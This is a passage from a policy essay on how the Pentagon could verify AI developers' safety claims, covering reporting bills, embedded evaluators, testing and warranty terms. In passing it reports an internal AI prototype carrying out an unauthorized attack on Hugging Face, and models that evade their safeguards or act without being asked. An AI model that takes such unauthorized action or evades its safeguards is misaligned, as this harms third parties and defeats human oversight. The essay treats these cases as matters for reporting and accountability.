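Michael's memo objected to the contract terms, the supposed approval role and Anthropic's statements to the press, so the Department did not punish the company simply for admitting that Claude was unreliable. Another developer could tell the Department that its model isn't fit for autonomous weapons, accept "any lawful use" and let the military decide whether to use the model that way. The warning would keep most of its safety value, provided that someone in the Department acted on it.

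But the memo also criticized Anthropic because one of its executives had questioned a use of Claude. It isn't clear from the record whether the executive doubted that Claude could do the job or thought the operation was wrong. An engineer at another company who worries about how a command uses a model might now prefer not to ask. The Department needs to hear such questions, because the engineer may know of a weakness that the command does not.

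Even a small chance of a similar dispute could affect what a company says. Suppose a developer thinks a frank warning about a weakness has a 2 per cent chance of leading to a dispute that would cost it $3 billion. The warning then has an expected cost of $60 million. The developer would weigh that against the harm to itself if the weakness caused a failure on a classified network, which the public might never hear about. Many companies would still give the warning because it is right, but the Department shouldn't make doing so expensive.

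In the California case, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the government's actions could chill professional debate about the dangers of AI. Trade associations said their members feared similar treatment. These groups supported Anthropic and were predicting an effect they had not measured. In its April order, the D.C. Circuit found that Anthropic had not shown that the dispute had chilled its own speech, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported.

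Developers have continued to publish unfavorable findings. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in August, and OpenAI released the awkward results in the GPT-6 Astra card and then shelved that model's successor in September. But California law now requires some of this disclosure, and none of it was about military uses. If a developer has become less frank in private briefings to the Pentagon, no outsider would know, and the officials at the briefing might not either.

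Hegseth's remark that the other vendors had never raised Anthropic's concerns is therefore hard to interpret. The vendors may have tested their models for autonomous warfare and found them good enough. They may have thought the decision was the Department's to make. Or they may never have run the tests, in which case their silence was no evidence of whether their models were safer than Claude.

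## Ways to check or replace the developer's word

A duty to report would make a developer's silence easier to interpret. If a contract obliges a developer to report every dangerous failure it finds, a developer that reports nothing has either found nothing or broken the contract. Without such a duty, it may have found a failure and decided not to mention it. The Department could also rely on independent evaluators, test the models itself, or write contracts that penalize false safety claims.

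| Check | What the buyer could learn | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to disclose | Failures and thefts that only the developer knows about | The developer misses an incident or decides that it is too minor to report |
| Independent evaluator | Whether an outsider who has seen inside evidence agrees with the developer | The developer limits the scope or redacts the evidence |
| Government testing | How well one version does one military job | Testers are too few, or work for the office that wants the model approved |
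| Contract terms | Little directly, but the developer gains a reason to look for faults and report them | The wording is loose, or the Department doesn't enforce it |

### The Banks–Gillibrand bill

In October 2026 Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act. The bill would give the defense secretary 180 days to write reporting rules for companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). These companies would have to disclose how they protect their models, who has access to the weights and training, and past cases in which a model evaded its safeguards or acted without being asked.

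A company would have 72 hours to report a national security incident, such as the theft of model weights. It would have seven days to report a vulnerability or worrying behaviour after discovering that the problem is material. At least every 90 days, it would have to certify that everything it had told the Department was still accurate and complete.

The certification may be the most valuable part. A system card can go out of date without anyone lying, but someone at the company would have to sign a new statement every quarter. Knowingly making a materially false statement to the federal government is a crime, so the signer would have good reason to ask the engineers what had changed.

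The $100 million threshold could exclude important agreements, depending on how the final rules measure a deal. The 2025 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic would qualify based on their $200 million ceilings, but not based on the roughly $2 million the Department obligated at signing. A start-up such as Reflection might fall below the threshold either way, although its models have the shortest public record.

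The bill is also mainly about security. Its rules would protect the Department from risks "arising from the security practices of such contractors", as Vincent quotes the text. Fox's *Sen Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs* reports that Banks is particularly concerned about Chinese nationals who work at American AI companies. But a model that invents a detail in one summary out of 50 could do great harm in an intelligence unit without any security breach, so the unit would still have to measure that error rate itself.

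### Gillibrand's broader bill

Gillibrand had introduced a more ambitious bill, S. 4656, in June. The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026) has no dollar threshold. It applies to any company that provides a frontier model to the Department under a contract or any "other agreement", which should include prototype agreements. Starting 30 days after the bill became law, the Department would have to put a reporting clause in new agreements. It would have to add one to existing agreements within 90 days.

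The deadlines are again 72 hours and seven days, but the test for seven-day reports is stricter. A company must report a behaviour that the Department's guidance lists or that "a reasonable person would deem likely to be material", so it could not leave a problem unreported just because it considered the problem minor.

The reporting clause in S. 4656 would have applied to the attack on Hugging Face. It covers incidents involving any model the contractor has developed, including internal prototypes like the one mainly responsible for the attack, and lists "unauthorized autonomous action" among the behaviours to report. OpenAI would have had seven days from discovering such behaviour to report it, and the Department would then have had seven days to notify Congress. But OpenAI didn't notice the attack at the time, and a reporting duty can help a company notice an incident sooner only by giving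 it a reason to look.

S. 4656 would also require tests before the riskiest deployments. It classifies "intelligence support to lethal targeting" as high-consequence, which would cover a unit that uses Astra to nominate targets. Before the unit could use the model in real operations, a senior official would have to confirm in writing that the Department itself had completed realistic tests, including under enemy attack where feasible, and documented the model's known failures. A developer's system card would not meet this requirement.

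But the bill lets the defense secretary choose any official at or above the rank of under secretary to approve the tests. That could be the under secretary for research and engineering, who oversees the office that buys the models and would also receive the companies' incident reports. The bill reduces this conflict of interest by also sending the reports to others, including the NSA's AI security centre and US Cyber Command. It does not require anyone other than the officials responsible for buying the models to approve the tests.

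S. 4656 also prohibits most autonomous weapons and restricts the use of AI to analyse people in the United States. Those provisions raise large political questions, which make the bill harder to pass than one about reporting alone. The October bill is narrower and has a Republican sponsor.

### Did either bill enter the 2027 defence act?

Neither had become law by mid-October. The House passed its version of the annual defence act in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). The Senate text was still the one its Armed Services Committee had approved when Cooper and Burke compared the two chambers' texts on 15 October (2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*).

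The reporting proposal does appear in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), which the committee reported on 15 June, as section 1634, "Insider threat reporting and voluntary guidance for large artificial intelligence contractors". The heading closely matches the Banks–Gillibrand bill of October, and Banks has spoken of working on such a measure in the defence act. The October bill therefore looks like a second route for a proposal that was already in the committee's bill. The committee's bill does not include S. 4656 as a whole, although another section deals with human oversight of the use of force.

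The House has considered a much weaker version. The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Representative Ronny Jackson of Texas offered in June, would have the Department issue security guidance to AI contractors but states that they don't have to follow it. The guidance might help careful companies, but it would not give the Department any new information from careless ones.

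A separate proposal, Section 1501 of the House Armed Services Committee's May draft, would create a single programme to collect reports of AI incidents and vulnerabilities, including near misses, from across the Department. If a problem needed a Department-wide response, someone would have to verify the repair before operational use continued. The draft would also protect contractors and staff who report in good faith by barring the Department from taking "adverse contract action" on the basis of the report alone. After the dispute with Anthropic, that protection might matter as much as a deadline, because it makes it less risky to give a frank warning.

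The House and Senate proposals would work best together. Section 1501 covers AI systems within the Department, so it would probably miss an attack that began in OpenAI's own tests. The Senate proposals would collect reports of such an attack but do less to collect a soldier's report that a summary left out a missile battery.

### The British directive

As the buyer, the UK Ministry of Defence requires its own teams to assess and document an AI system's risks throughout the system's life. This requirement is in JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, a directive it published in November 2024, which also makes named senior officers responsible for the work.

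Under this approach, an official can't excuse a missing test by pointing out that the supplier never mentioned one. Its weakness is that a directive to officials doesn't bind a company. If a British team needs a developer's training records and the contract doesn't provide them, the team can only document the gap. The American bills have the opposite weakness. Companies would submit reports, but those would help only if someone in the Department had to read them and act.

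### Evaluators inside the companies

Independent evaluators can see evidence that a developer will not publish. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. It can't veto METR's reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with four "embedded assessors": Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

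These arrangements are a big improvement on the three days that Apollo had with GPT-6 Astra. An evaluator who stays for months can follow up on a strange result, talk to the engineers and see whether a fix worked. But unlike the regulator a bank examiner works for, METR can't fine the company it examines. Anthropic invited METR in and could presumably decline to renew the arrangement.

How much an evaluator adds also depends on whether it tests what the developer didn't. Suppose a developer's tests catch 80 per cent of serious faults and an evaluator's catch 60 per cent. If their misses are unrelated, together they miss only 8 per cent (0.2 × 0.4). If the agreed scope only lets the evaluator repeat some of the developer's tests, together they still miss 20 per cent. A buyer reading a favourable review should therefore find out what the developer placed out of scope.

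METR's November assessment shows the other limit, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. No published term of the Pentagon's agreements gives it the right to see the full version. METR presumably could not share it without Anthropic's permission, and Anthropic has little reason to give that permission for a department that has labelled the company a supply chain risk.

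The case for letting a defence customer see the evidence is still strong. Anthropic wanted to keep it from competitors, and the Pentagon doesn't train frontier models. Federal employees who disclose a company's trade secrets can go to prison, and the Freedom of Information Act exempts confidential commercial information from release. Some risk remains because officials sometimes leave for jobs at rival companies. A contract could reduce that risk by allowing only a few named, cleared officials to read the report, in the developer's office and without copying it.

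A less demanding option would be for the evaluator to tell the buyer whether anything in the redacted material changes its conclusion for the buyer's intended use. The buyer would still have to trust the evaluator's answer, but the evaluator would have read the evidence and wouldn't be selling the model.

The full November assessment might not help the intelligence unit much, because it concerned how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, while the unit needs to know about invented details and planted reports. The assessment matters more to officials who plan how much testing capacity the Department will need. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation has proposed making companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). Such a rule would make the government less dependent on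 a developer's willingness to let evaluators in.

### What the government has promised to test

The government took several steps towards its own testing in 2026. A June executive order provided for developers to submit covered models voluntarily. A national security memorandum set a 120-day deadline for common test methods. On 29 September, several companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The 2026 defence act had already ordered the Pentagon to create its model-assessment team.

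| Measure | What it provides | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order | Voluntary submission of covered models | Gives no right to test a model that a developer withholds |
| Memorandum | Common test methods in 120 days | Sets a deadline for methods, which are not yet results |
| Assessment team | A team by June 2026, a framework by June 2027 and assessments of major systems by January 2028 | The framework and assessments are not yet due |
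| Accord | Internal safety teams and outside auditors by 31 December | Not yet due |

So far, the public can see mostly deadlines. The government may have tested submitted models in secret, but neither the order nor the memorandum is evidence that anyone has tested the version soldiers are using. In August, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that the administration was developing safety measures with the companies in secret and that lawmakers attacked its strategy as "ad-hoc".

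Common test methods would still be an improvement, because a developer could no longer pick the measure it did best on. The government would have to keep some of the questions private and replace them regularly.

Under a voluntary scheme, a developer can decline to submit a worrying model, which is the kind the Pentagon most needs tested. The Pentagon could fix this for its own purchases without a new law by refusing to deploy any model that had not gone through the tests. Developers that did not want the Pentagon's business could still decline.

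The assessment team has a firmer legal basis. WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) gives June 2026 as the deadline for setting it up, but outsiders can't easily tell how far that work has progressed. The team is also in an awkward position because it sits under the head of the office that buys the models and is supposed to deploy them quickly. Its assessments would carry more weight if it had to send them to Congress unaltered, as DOT&E does with its reports on major weapons.

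The same act also increases the pressure to move fast. Section 1521 sets mandatory timelines for officials who authorise cloud platforms and applications, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. With a deadline for the security review and a separate, slower schedule for assessing the model, the Pentagon could easily be using a model long before anyone has assessed it.

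Under the accord, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported on 3 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start before they have a standard to audit against. If each company chooses and pays its own auditor, the auditors will have the same conflict of interest as those in Gujarat. The government could reduce that conflict by assigning and paying the auditors itself. Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, which also have classified-network agreements, are not among the six.

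### Making a wrong claim expensive

The Department can decide what a developer is liable for, but it can't reproduce the perfect enforcement that made liability so effective in the credence-goods experiment.

The most practical warranty covers facts within the developer's control. The developer could warrant that the delivered version is the one it tested, that it has handed over all its safety results, and that it has disclosed every change to the safeguards. If it breached the warranty, it would pay for new tests and repair or replace the model. A warranty that a model will never invent a target would be worthless, because no honest developer could give it. Ford's warranty on the Sergeant York covered too little, because it included the contract's specifications but not performance in battle.

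The Department could cover performance by tying part of the payment to an independent test, but it would need to set the pass mark carefully. Suppose the intelligence unit wants fewer than one bad summary in 1,000 and pays that part only if testers find no bad summaries in 3,000. A model that only just misses the standard would pass about 5 per cent of the time, which protects the buyer. But a model with a third of the allowed error rate would pass only 37 per cent of the time, so a good developer would usually miss the payment through bad luck.

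A test of 10,000 summaries that allowed up to four errors would be fairer. The model that just misses the standard would pass about 3 per cent of the time, and the better one about 76 per cent. But the larger test would take much more labour. At 15 minutes a summary, checking 3,000 takes 750 hours, or about a month's work for five people. Checking 10,000 takes 2,500 hours, or a month's work for 16 people, which is more people than the Pentagon's responsible AI office had posts for.

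The False Claims Act already makes companies liable for false statements, but the Department can weaken that liability by accident. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court held that a false claim must concern something material to the government's decision to pay. If officials keep paying after they learn that a company has left out required test results, the company can argue that the results were never material. The contract should state that the results are material, and officials should withhold payment when any are missing.

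Congress may make a bigger change to the rules. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) objects that both chambers' bills would presume the government has government purpose rights in every deliverable. A contractor that wanted a narrower licence would need "clear and convincing evidence". The presumption would make it easier to share a developer's test results with another agency or an outside evaluator. But it would cover only what a company delivers, giving developers a new reason to keep weights and training records off the list of deliverables.

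### Minimum terms in plain words

A short set of terms could support all four kinds of check:

1. The company will tell the Department within 72 hours if anyone steals or tampers with a model. It will report dangerous behaviour by any model it has built, including one it doesn't sell, within seven days. The Department will report serious failures in use to the company, as far as secrecy allows.
2. The company will let its independent evaluators show their full reports to named officials with clearances, including passages it redacts for the public.
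3. For every version in use, the company will give government testers access with the safeguards off, and the logs they need to interpret the results.
4. The company will give 30 days' notice of any change to the model or its safeguards and list what will change. The Department may retest before it accepts the change, and the old version will stay available until it has done so. The company may make urgent security repairs at once.
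5. The company warrants that it has delivered all its safety results for this version, good and bad, with the number of trials. If that is untrue, it will pay for new tests and repair or replace the model.
6. The Department will hold back 10 per cent of the price until testers who work for neither the company nor the buying office have run the agreed test and the model has passed.
7. The Department will not penalise the company for reporting a weakness in good faith, though it may stop using the model for the affected job.

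The fourth term would matter most for a product that changes every few months. If three developers each released a new version every quarter, the Department would have to run 12 retests a year. If each 3,000-summary test took five people a month, testing every version would occupy five people all year and cost about $1.4 million at $150 an hour. The Department could afford that for one job, such as summarising reports, but the cost would grow with every additional high-risk use, so the Department would have to choose which uses justify it.

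### Would these terms drive sellers away?

Companies avoid customers who attach too many conditions. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warns that a proposed limit on contractors' share buybacks would signal that defence work comes with "punitive strings attached" and could push some companies out altogether. Its complaint is about how companies spend their profits, but the reasoning could also apply to AI reporting. If one developer left, the Pentagon would have few others to turn to.

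However, many of the terms require things that developers already do for others. Under California's SB 53, developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Anthropic and OpenAI have given outside evaluators access, and OpenAI gave the UK's AI Security Institute versions of its models with safeguards off. A developer would have trouble explaining why the US military should get less. One argument for putting the reporting terms in law is that they would then apply to every supplier, so no developer would lose business to a less open rival by accepting them.

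Developers are more likely to object to giving testers access with safeguards off and to tying payment to test results. A developer may reasonably fear that testers will leak a dangerous version, or that an unlucky test result will cost it $20 million on a $200 million agreement. Limiting this access to a secure site and the payment terms to high-risk uses would address most of these concerns. The Department could give start-ups longer deadlines, but it shouldn't waive their incident reports, because a small company's weights are no harder to steal than a large company's.

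The objection about delay is strongest against the right to retest, because soldiers might have to wait a month for a better model. But incident reports, certifications and evaluators' access run alongside deployment without delaying it. The 30 days' notice would also let testers start before a model's public release, giving them up to 60 days while still meeting Hegseth's goal. For travel orders, the Department could accept an update at once and retest it later.

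A developer might still accept the terms for office work but refuse them for targeting. The Department could then buy that developer's model for office work and look for another developer's model for targeting. If every developer refused, officials would have to decide whether the military advantage was worth using a model whose safety nobody outside the company had checked. They could record in writing what was decided and who decided it.
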